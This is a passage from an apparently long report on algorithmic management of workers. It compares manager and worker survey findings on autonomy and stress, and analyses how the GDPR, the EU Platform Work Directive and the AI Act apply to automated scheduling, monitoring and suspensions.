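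A short task can still isolate a first reaction. The caption experiment shows that people write differently for an AI judge within an hour, and there is little reason to think a longer job would remove the temptation to please the software. A short task is much weaker evidence that workers don't mind something, because someone who isn't bothered by losing a $1.30 bonus may react differently to an unfair rating that determines next year's pay.

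Researchers can't ethically let software dismiss randomly chosen people. But an employer with many sites could randomly choose where software drafts the first warning for lateness and where a manager does, then record resignations, sick leave and appeals for a couple of years. The employer would also need to keep track of people who left. Nobody quit during the month at the lender, but over several years the workers who most dislike a software boss are the most likely to leave, and surveying only those who remain would make the system look more popular than it was.

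## What large surveys find about working conditions

Surveys reach far more people than the experiments did, in ordinary jobs where software can affect a worker's hours and pay for years. But employers decide who works under the software, so assignment isn't random.

Managers surveyed by the OECD generally reported better decisions, while workers surveyed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Eurofound generally reported less control and more strain.

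### What managers told the OECD

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about the software their firms used. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm used at least one of fifteen kinds of tool.

| | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
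| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also use many more tools. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms used at least ten of the fifteen tools. Most European firms in the survey used three to five, and most Japanese firms used one, according to Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues.

Outside the United States, firms were more hesitant about tools that collect personal data or affect someone's pay or access to work. Across the six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to penalise poor performance. Only a minority of firms, therefore, use software to issue warnings, as Amazon did in Baltimore. Firms that had adopted no tools most often cited cost. In every country except the United States, the next most common reasons were staff resistance and concern for workers.

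Of the managers who used such tools, 60% said the tools had improved their decisions. They said they had more information, decided faster and felt freer to make decisions. Nobody checked whether the decisions were better. The meta-analysis that Riso and colleagues cite found no average gain in performance from electronic monitoring, and in Peru the program assigned cases worse than the managers did. The managers may still be right, since a quicker or better-informed decision doesn't always make staff produce more. But more data can also make people more confident without making them more accurate.

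American managers commonly thought the tools made decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no change or an increase in bias.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%). Some couldn't follow the software's logic (27%), and some thought it gave too little protection to workers' physical and mental health (27%). Not being able to follow the logic weakens human review, because a manager who can't tell why a program has proposed a warning can't judge whether it is justified. According to the OECD, the United States had both the highest adoption and the largest share of managers with concerns, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main cause of those concerns.

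Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD didn't measure whether these safeguards work.

### From 79% of firms to 24% of workers

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and eight of the firms each use scheduling software for 25 call-centre workers. Then 80% of the firms have adopted algorithmic management, but it affects only 20% of the workers.

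The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) estimates that 42.3% of EU workers are exposed to algorithmic management and that the share could rise to 55.5% in the medium term. In a workforce of about 200 million, that would add some 26 million people. The OECD counts firms instead of workers, so a tool that only one department uses makes the whole firm an adopter in its count but adds only that department's staff to the EU estimate.

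| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms in four European countries with at least one of fifteen tools | 79% |
| European Parliamentary Research Service | EU workers exposed to algorithmic management | 42.3% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers whose shifts an automatic system allocates | 24% |
| Eurofound | EU employees whose working hours a computer program determines | 10% |

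The last two figures both come from workers' answers about scheduling, yet one is more than twice the other. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked whether a digital device automatically allocated people's shifts, and workers whose manager writes the rota and sends it out through an app might say yes. Eurofound asked whether a computer program determined working hours, which sounds more like a decision by the software. The two surveys give similar figures for task allocation (21% and 18%), where this confusion is less likely.

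Algorithmic management appears to be growing. In a 2022 pilot survey by the Joint Research Centre, just over 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers said a digital device allocated their shifts. Two years later the figures were 23% and 32%. Interviewers spoke to workers in person for the pilot but by telephone for the later survey, so some of the rise may come from the change of method.

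### What workers told the Joint Research Centre

The later survey, AIM-WORK, is the largest of the three, with about 70,000 respondents. Interviewers reached them by calling random mobile numbers in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025. Random calls are less likely to attract people with a grievance than the social media advertisements used to recruit Amazon warehouse staff and American shop workers for the other surveys. People can still decline, but they do so before they know much about the questions.

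Interviewers asked about eight traditional management tasks that an automatic system might now do with little or no human input. Such systems allocated shifts for 24% of employees and tasks for 21%. They awarded points or prizes to 13%, ranked 12% against their colleagues and gave instructions to 10%. They could cancel the shifts of 7% after a poor rating. They set the pace of work for 5% and used customers' ratings to assign jobs to 4%.

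Monitoring, which the researchers treat separately, is more common. Employers digitally track the hours of 37% of workers and use cameras to watch 14%. Some jobs involve far more monitoring. For example, 60% of lorry drivers have a tracker in their vehicle, compared with 9% of workers overall.

People whose only digital tool at work is a phone or tablet reported the most algorithmic management, with an average of 1.6 of the eight practices, compared with 0.9 among people who use only a computer. Couriers who work from a phone resemble this group, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that ordinary employers are adopting the methods of delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

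Self-employed people reported nearly as much algorithmic management as employees. For example, 20% of the self-employed said an automatic system allocated their working time. Some may use scheduling software to organise themselves, but others probably depend on a client or platform much as Uber drivers do.

### How large the differences are

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by the combination of software they faced. They classed a third of workers as using digital tools without significant monitoring or algorithmic management, and compared the other groups with this one. They adjusted for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, pay, time in the job, union representation, firm size and country of birth. The table gives the remaining differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

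| Group | Share of workers | Autonomy | Choice of hours | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No digital tools at all | 6% | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring of computer activity, plus automatic evaluation | 9% | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Tracking of location or movement, plus automatic direction | 7% | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| All four kinds of software | 2% | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.18 |

Most of the remaining workers face a milder mix, with differences of less than 0.1 on all three measures. The second group is mostly office staff, and its differences in autonomy and stress could be due to chance.

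The largest difference in the table is −0.30, for the autonomy of workers under all four kinds of software. Suppose each of these workers were paired with someone who works under little or none of the software but is alike in everything the researchers adjusted for. If the answers follow a bell curve, the worker under the software would report less autonomy in about 59 of every 100 pairs. If the software made no difference, the split would be 50–50. For stress, the split is about 55 to 45. These differences are modest, but three or four million people in the EU work under all four kinds.

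Workers without digital tools reported less autonomy than those whom software tracks and directs, but they were also the least stressed. Many of them do manual work under a supervisor, such as cleaning.

Before the adjustments, workers under all four kinds of software earned half a standard deviation less than the comparison group. The adjustments eliminated this gap, which suggests that employers had put the software into jobs that already paid less. The stress gap shrank by about a fifth, and the autonomy gap barely changed, falling from 0.32 to 0.30.

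The remaining gap may have causes other than the software, because the adjustments use broad categories. A train driver and a lorry driver count as having the same occupation in the same sector, but the train driver has less autonomy because he or she has to follow signals and a timetable whether or not software is involved. All the factors together, including the software, account for only 3.4% of the variation in autonomy between workers, so most of what makes one job freer than another is missing from the data.

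### Pace, instructions and piled-up tools

In July 2026, two researchers at the Joint Research Centre used the same survey to look at each practice separately (Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani, 2026). They found that workers under algorithmic management generally had less autonomy, found it harder to take a break and felt more stress, but the size of these differences, and sometimes their direction, depended on the practice. Software that directs people's tasks and pace had the strongest association with both reduced discretion and more intense work.

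These practices are also among the rarest. Software sets the pace for one worker in twenty and allocates shifts for about one in four, so an average over all algorithmic management mostly reflects its milder forms. In the earlier analysis by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, a combined score for automatic direction had a correlation of only −0.04 with being able to take breaks, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. That score depended much more on shift allocation than on pace, so the weak correlation could easily hide a larger problem for workers such as Amazon pickers, whose breaks count against their work rate.

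Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani also found that combining several practices tends to make outcomes worse, by the amounts shown in the table above. If the effects simply added up, workers under all four kinds of software would have an autonomy gap of about 0.14, the sum of the gaps for the two groups that face two kinds each (0.11 and 0.03). The actual gap is more than twice that, and the stress gap is about three times the corresponding sum.

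One plausible explanation is that the tools reinforce each other. A driver can more easily ignore a tracker that records stops if no program also ranks drivers by delivery time. Another explanation is that employers who install all the tools are also stricter in other ways, such as in how they treat lateness or sick leave. The survey can't separate the effects of this strictness from those of the software. The exact figure is also uncertain because the group is small.

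### Benefits, and jobs that were already hard

Eurofound's analysis of algorithmic management covers employees in the EU and draws on its 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed more than 36,600 people in person in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts people who say a computer program does the task to a large or to some extent, so the software need not be in full control.

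Employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands of nearly every kind, especially workload, time pressure and emotional strain. Results for resources such as support were more mixed. Automated scheduling and performance monitoring had the strongest association with job strain, and automated task allocation had the weakest.

Performance monitoring was the practice most consistently associated with poor health and wellbeing. Employees who were both monitored and under strain reported more exhaustion and work-family conflict, and less engagement, than either factor alone would predict. Eurofound describes this extra effect as small.

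This seems to conflict with AIM-WORK, where monitored and evaluated office staff were no more stressed than others, but the two surveys may describe different people. Eurofound's question covers anyone whose performance a program monitors, including a warehouse picker with a scanner. The AIM-WORK group consists of people whose employer watches their computer use, calls or online activity. They are better paid on average and can often work from home. Eurofound also found the worst results among employees whose jobs were already demanding, so an average for all office staff could hide a problem in call centres, for example.

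The task-allocation results also look inconsistent because the two surveys measure different things. A program that decides which parcel a driver delivers next allocates work, while one that dictates the route and the minutes per stop controls how the driver does the work. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found the strongest associations for this kind of control.

Some results favour the software. Eurofound found that automated task allocation was associated with more contact between colleagues, and with technology both creating and removing tasks. Automated scheduling slightly reduced the effects of strain for people in the hardest jobs, although employees with automated schedules reported more strain on average. Perhaps people with heavy workloads value a rota that follows a rule. But the scheduling result was only marginally significant, and Eurofound tested three functions against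 several outcomes, so it could be due to chance.

The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) calls the worsening of working conditions "avoidable and far from generalised". A 2026 journal editorial, *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, similarly argues that the software isn't harmful in itself and can limit or widen autonomy depending on its design and purpose. AIM-WORK's findings on AI tools offer some support for this view. Three in ten workers had used an AI tool such as a chatbot for work in the previous year, and most of them said it had made their work easier. But they mostly used these tools by choice, whereas workers don't choose the software that sets their pace.

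Reviews of earlier research tend to find harm to workers, but much of that research consists of interviews and case studies. These can show how software speeds up work in a particular warehouse, but they are poor evidence of how often it does so. Researchers also tend to visit workplaces known for problems. The large surveys partly correct for these limitations, and they show smaller average differences than the best-known cases suggest.

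### Differences between countries

Software allocates tasks to 40% of workers in Poland and 7% in Greece. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found that the negative associations between this kind of software and job quality were almost entirely confined to Central and Eastern Europe. In Western countries, workers under the same kinds of software generally had jobs of about the same quality as other workers' jobs. An EU-wide average therefore understates the problem in some countries and exaggerates it in others.

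The researchers take this contrast as evidence that labour market institutions matter, including Germany's works councils, which can limit what an employer installs. Industry could also explain the contrast, because factories use more tracking and direction and Eastern Europe has more factories. But Germany also has many factories and uses relatively little of this software, which suggests that industry is not the whole explanation.

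Employers may also be using the software for different purposes. Software allocates tasks for 35% of workers in Finland and 40% in Poland, but it sets the pace of work for 2% in Finland and 12% in Poland. Since pace has one of the strongest associations with lost discretion, this difference alone could make algorithmic management look harmless in Finland and harmful in Poland. Institutions may be the reason Finnish employers rarely automate the pace, in which case the two explanations are compatible. Researchers could test this by comparing Finnish and Polish workers whose pace is set by software, though the Finnish sample includes only about 50 of them.

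### Why managers and workers disagree

The surveys disagree partly because they asked about different things. The OECD asked managers about the quality of their decisions, while the other surveys asked workers about their own hours, pace and stress. For example, a call-centre manager who once listened to a few calls a week can now see figures for every call and act on them the same day. The manager and the staff would both be right if the manager reported more information and freedom to decide and the staff reported less freedom because they can no longer pause between calls unnoticed.

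Managers and workers also see different parts of the system. If a manager edits a rota drafted by software and then posts it, the manager will report a scheduling tool, but the staff may not. Their accounts of safeguards can differ for the same reason. In the OECD's survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms said their firm consults workers or their representatives. In AIM-WORK, only about half of the people who knew their employer monitored them said it had told them so explicitly. The surveys cover different countries, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a firm can consult a few representatives without other workers hearing about it.

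Managers and workers both have reasons to give biased answers. A manager who helped choose a system may be reluctant to call it a mistake, and a worker who is angry with an employer may rate everything about the job more harshly, including the software. Still, their views are closer than the headline figures suggest, since more than a quarter of the managers using these tools thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' health.

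### Who is missing from the answers

Surveys can miss much of the harm because workers who quit over the software are no longer counted among its users. Suppose a program raises stress from 5 to 9 out of 10 for 20 of a firm's 100 workers and leaves the rest at 5. The average rises from 5 to 5.8. If half of those 20 quit, the average among the remaining workers is about 5.4, so a survey would find only slightly more than half of the original increase. Those who left may also carry some of their stress into jobs without the software, which would further narrow the measured difference between workers who use it and workers who don't.

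Firms also choose whether to adopt the tools, and many that rejected them did so because of staff resistance or concern for workers. If the software would have done the most damage in those workplaces, results at the firms that adopted it will look better than they would at a typical firm. The user ratings also leave out managers whose firms tried a tool and abandoned it.

Other gaps could bias the results in either direction. AIM-WORK could include only people who speak the national language, which leaves out some migrants in warehouses and delivery. Workers who don't know that software monitors them end up in the comparison group, which makes any real difference look smaller. Workers under strain may be quicker to notice monitoring, which would make the difference look larger. Each worker reports both the software and the stress, so a bad week can affect both answers.

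Neither worker survey followed the same people over time. A survey that interviewed workers again a year later, including those who had changed jobs, could compare each person's answers before and after their employer installed a program. Lasting differences between workers, such as those between a train driver and a lorry driver, would then not affect the comparison. Eurofound also wants closer study of how companies combine these tools, because two firms can give the same survey answer while using the software very differently.

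## European Union law

Works councils and other labour institutions differ between EU countries, but three EU laws that cover management software are meant to apply in all of them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the French data protection authority used against Amazon, limits the decisions that software may make alone. The Platform Work Directive protects people who get work through apps such as Uber's. The AI Act sets requirements for certain AI systems, including some that manage staff. The GDPR and the AI Act bind companies directly, while the Platform Work Directive requires governments to write its rules into national law by a deadline.

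### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Losing a platform account cuts off a worker's income, which is similarly significant. A software system's choice of the next shelf for a warehouse worker to visit almost certainly falls outside the rule.

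There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person have a human step in, give their side and contest the decision. Software deciding alone may use sensitive data, such as data about health or union membership, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

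Employers can rarely rely on consent, because it has to be freely given. The European Parliament's December 2025 resolution on software at work calls free consent "highly unlikely" when one side has so much more power. The contract exception is more useful to employers, but they have to show that automation is necessary. A company that receives 100,000 applications for 50 jobs can argue that its staff couldn't read them all, but a company that suspends 30 couriers a week would struggle to show that its staff couldn't review each case.

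Article 22 of the GDPR is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee has to approve each suspension, the company can argue that the article doesn't apply. Europe's data protection authorities reject token approvals in their joint guidelines, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly found Uber's human checks insufficient. But under the same ruling, a meaningful check also ends a worker's right to an explanation of the software's logic.

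In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to argue that a person, rather than software, made a decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated a score for a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that largely determines whether a driver keeps her account could count as the decision, even if an employee signs the letter closing it. But the case was about lending, and an employer could argue that its managers consider more than a score.

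Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

The GDPR may become less useful to workers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would let companies refuse some requests from people for their own personal data if the purpose isn't to protect that data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal weakens all workers' data protection rights. The institute is a union body, but its concern is reasonable. On a strict reading, an Uber driver who requests her trip records to check her pay isn't protecting her data. Binns and colleagues could not have studied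 258 drivers' pay without such requests.

### What platforms may no longer do

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers decisions that software takes or supports, so most of a platform's duties under it still apply when an employee gives the final approval.

The directive also presumes that a person is an employee if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed. The directive's rules on data, explanations and suspensions also protect people who really are self-employed, while its safety duties protect only employees.

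A platform's monitoring and decision software may not:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives
- collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will join a union, strike or use another fundamental right
- infer characteristics such as ethnicity, migration status, health, religion or sexual orientation
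- identify someone by comparing their face or other biometric data with a database of many people.

Delivery platforms that check couriers' faces at intervals can probably continue, as long as they compare each selfie only with that courier's own photograph.

The bans target particular kinds of data, so they would miss some unfair systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its software cut couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through sickness or a strike. The software disregarded the reason for an absence, as attendance points often do, so it didn't need to predict a strike or infer an illness.

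Platforms must also give workers a plainly written document by their first working day. It must list the systems in use, the data they collect, the main factors in their decisions, how much each factor counts, and the grounds on which the platform may restrict an account. The Uber drivers had to go to court for comparable information.

At least every two years, the platform has to evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, for example if a reviewer repeatedly overrules its fraud-detection software.

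Only a person may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that causes equivalent harm.

The directive requires platforms that employ their workers to assess the risks of accidents, strain injuries and stress, and bars them from using software in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. The ban on undue pressure is the directive's only direct limit on the pace of work. The directive doesn't define the term, so courts and labour inspectors will have to decide when pressure becomes undue.

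Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they introduce such systems or change them substantially, and must give workers a private channel for talking to each other. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives if they need one.

### A courier suspended overnight

Suppose Elena delivers meals in Milan through an app. At 23:40 on a Friday, a faulty GPS chip makes her phone report two locations several kilometres apart within a minute. The platform's software flags her for faking her location and blocks her account.

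Under the GDPR alone, Elena would have a fair case, because software made the decision and she has lost her income. The platform could reply that automatic blocking is necessary for its contract with her. Even if that argument succeeded, she could demand that a person hear her side. The platform would normally have a month to respond and could take two more in complex cases.

Under the directive, the software may flag Elena, but an employee must review the case and decide whether to block her. If nobody is on duty at 23:40, the platform must wait, which gives someone who really is faking deliveries a few more hours to do it. The same rule appears to forbid the short automatic blocks that a manager described to Dasgupta and colleagues.

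If an employee suspends Elena at 23:50, the platform must give her written reasons by the time the suspension takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss the case. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software.

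If Elena earns €70 a day, six days a week, she could still lose €840 in the two weeks before she gets an answer, and the directive doesn't require the platform to restore her account in the meantime. It is also unclear whether she would get the money back, because an employee who made an honest mistake based on misleading evidence may not have infringed her rights.

Mistaken suspensions may be common. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report on the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers, or about one in seven of all respondents. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, but the survey may also have missed workers who lost their accounts for good.

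### Four countries on time

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report that cites the news site EUobserver. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.

Haász writes that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans. France's labour minister had said in advance that the country would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

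A courier in Berlin who loses her account on the same night as Elena is therefore in a much weaker position. A directive that a country hasn't transposed doesn't create duties for private companies, so she can't rely on it in a claim against the platform. German judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and she might be able to claim damages from the state. Otherwise she can rely only on the GDPR and ordinary German law.

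The Court of Justice can fine governments that transpose directives late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for a delay in transposing a directive on whistle-blowers. It fined Spain €6.8 million for delays with a directive on work-life balance, plus €19,700 for each further day, or about €7.2 million a year. The Commission has urged governments to transpose the platform directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

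Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports union warnings that some countries plan to use the law's implementation to weaken their existing labour laws.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk and allows them only under listed duties. At work, these include systems used to hire people, to decide on promotion, dismissal or the terms of a job, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and to monitor and evaluate people. A system that does only narrow preparatory work may fall outside this category, but not if it profiles people.

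The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. It does not cover programs that only carry out rules people have written. On a plain reading, the systems in earlier sections would be classified as follows, though regulators and courts may disagree.

| System | AI under the Act? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance program that adds a point for each late arrival | Probably not | No |
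| Program that learns to forecast demand and fills shifts by availability | Yes | Doubtful, since it doesn't judge individuals |
| Model that estimates who will miss Saturday's shift | Yes | Probably |
| Mona, the agent that manages the café in Stockholm | Yes | Probably, if it hires or evaluates staff |

Unlike the forecasting program, the attendance program can lead to someone losing their job. But it follows a fixed rule, so a law about AI doesn't apply to it, however much power an employer gives the program.

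Most of the duties fall on the companies that develop high-risk systems. According to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, employers only have to inform workers before using such a system and ensure human oversight. But employers also have to follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious problems. Anyone adversely affected by a significant decision that relies on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

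An employer can take on a developer's heavier duties under the EU's AI Act without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank staff for dismissal, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and the Act makes the employer responsible as if it had developed the system. Small firms that build their own AI manager from an ordinary chatbot subscription are the most likely to overlook this rule.

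None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed those for systems used at work to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported. The Act exempts most systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that installs a performance-rating model before then and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid the duties for years, although software that updates often is less likely to stay exempt.

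Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use software that detects irritation in its agents' voices, for example. But the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that looks for frustration in typed messages may be legal. The platform directive is broader, because it forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional state from any source.

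### Where employees have fewer rights

A courier and a warehouse picker may work under very similar software. The table compares their rights if both work in Italy.

| | Platform courier | Warehouse or shop employee |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or dismissal | A person must decide | Software may not decide alone, with exceptions |
| Explanation | For decisions that software took or supported | For decisions that software took alone and, under the AI Act, significant ones that rely on high-risk AI |
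| Advance notice | All monitoring and decision systems, with the main factors | How the employer uses personal data and, from December 2027, any high-risk AI |
| Time limit for a reply | Two weeks | One month, extendable |
| Pressure from software | No "undue pressure", if the courier is an employee | General duty to keep work safe |

National law can add protections for either employees or couriers, and ordinary dismissal law protects many employees better than couriers, who often have no employment contract. An employee can usually challenge a dismissal in court, but has a weaker right than a courier to learn how a program contributed to it.

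The less protected group, workers with ordinary jobs, is also the larger one. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The European Parliamentary Research Service counts 42.3% of workers as exposed to algorithmic management, which would be about 85 million people. The two groups overlap, but most of the 85 million must have ordinary jobs.

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that better enforcement of data protection law would not fill the gap. A company can handle data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The French case against Amazon, which left the pace of work untouched, supports their argument.

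### One refused day off

Suppose Carla, a warehouse worker in Turin, needs a Saturday off for hospital treatment. The leave program refuses her request within a second because two colleagues have already booked the day.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suppose a program refuses two workers leave for a Saturday, for the same reason. Carla would miss hospital treatment, which is probably a significant effect, while Beth would miss a weekend at the coast, which probably isn't. The program would probably break the rule only in Carla's case. If her employer relies on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, she can insist that a person reconsider, but a reply within a month may come after the Saturday has passed. If a clerk had clicked "confirm" on the refusal, the employer could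 argue that Article 22 doesn't apply.

If Carla gives her medical reason on the form and the program uses it, the decision relies on health data, so the stricter rule applies. This is another reason to send medical requests to a person.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, so it doesn't help Carla, who works in a warehouse. If she were a courier employed through an app, she could ask the platform to explain and review its refusal of her leave, and it might have to give written reasons. Software could still refuse the leave without a human making the decision, unless losing one day of leave counted as harm equivalent to a suspension.

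The AI Act probably doesn't apply either, since the program follows fixed rules. If the employer replaced it with a model that ranked requests by each worker's past absences, the system would probably be high-risk. From December 2027 the employer would have to tell Carla about the system and put a competent person in charge of it.

Whether Carla is entitled to the day depends on Italian law and her contract, and none of the three EU laws changes that. At most, they help her find out why the program refused her and get someone to review the decision.

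### Parliament's request for a law covering every worker

The European Parliament can't propose most laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. On 17 December 2025 it adopted a resolution on algorithmic management by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. In the resolution, Parliament pointed out that the platform directive leaves other workers "less protected" and asked for a proposal covering every worker and employer in the EU.

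Parliament takes most of its list from the directive, but parts of it go further. A person would have to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline. A rule like that would have stopped a system from ending Ibrahim Diallo's job. Workers could demand an explanation of any decision that software took or "substantially supported" on tasks, hours, pay, evaluation or discipline. If leave counts as working time, that would cover the refusal of Carla's leave, whether or not the program used AI.

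The strength of the request is debatable. In *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that members removed an explicit call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. Pape still describes the resolution as a call for a directive. The adopted text asks only for "a proposal", after an assessment of its effects on competitiveness and small firms.

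The Commission replied on 10 March 2026 that it would respond with a legislative act, but first wanted to hear from employers and unions and check how much existing law already covered. A parliamentary source called this "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026). The Commission plans to cover the subject in a wider Quality Jobs Act, and its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for action. The consultation ended on 28 September.

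Employers' groups object to new rules. BusinessEurope (2026), the main European employers' federation, argues that existing law is comprehensive and that more requirements would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions. It calls the platform directive "over-prescriptive" and unsuitable as a model for ordinary companies. Instead, it wants one guide to the rules employers already face. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, urged members of Parliament to reject the request.

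BusinessEurope lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work. One is the platform directive, which doesn't apply to most employers, and none of the other nine clearly entitles Carla to an explanation if a clerk has confirmed the program's refusal. But the complaint that these laws overlap has some merit. An employer that uses AI to rate staff will soon have to give workers one notice under the GDPR and another under the AI Act, and may also have to consult their representatives. A new law could add a fourth procedure or replace all three with one, depending on how carefully the Commission drafts it.

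The European Trade Union Confederation called for binding law in its reply to the first consultation (ETUC, 2026). In a July statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, it said the Commission's options were not ambitious enough and warned that non-legislative measures would not bring the change workers need. Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to be able to bargain, rather than only be consulted, over whether and how an employer introduces a system. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, but the result counts against the claim that giving workers a say must slow companies down.

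Both sides also appeal to public opinion. BusinessEurope cites a survey in which 62% of Europeans had a positive view of robots and AI at work. Parliament's resolution cites the same figure, along with the compatible findings that 73% think the technology makes people work faster and more than 80% support rules to protect workers' privacy.

The deadline for countries to implement the platform directive has only just passed, so experience with it can't yet settle the argument. Before the Commission's proposal becomes law, researchers could compare suspensions and appeals in the four countries that met the deadline with those in the countries that didn't.

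The Commission is due to present that proposal on 15 December 2026, but drafts have leaked. One would ban algorithms from firing workers, let unions request reviews of flawed systems and provide compensation for harm, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, reports a proposed ban on using AI with workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. National governments could allow exceptions, for example to detect fatigue in dangerous jobs. The text can still change before the Commission adopts it.

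After that, Parliament and the national governments would have to agree on the law. If it is a directive, each country would then need time to write it into national law. The Commission proposed the platform directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline that most countries have just missed. At the same pace, warehouse and shop workers would wait until the end of 2031.

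## Laws and bills in the United States and Australia

Congress has never passed a law on algorithmic management, so American workers' rights against software decisions depend mainly on state law. California and Colorado have written rules on decisions about individuals, such as dismissals. New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has extended its workplace safety law, which also covers hazards such as noise and heavy lifting, to software that assigns work.

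### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which covered employees and independent contractors. It regulated "automated decision systems", programs based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement.

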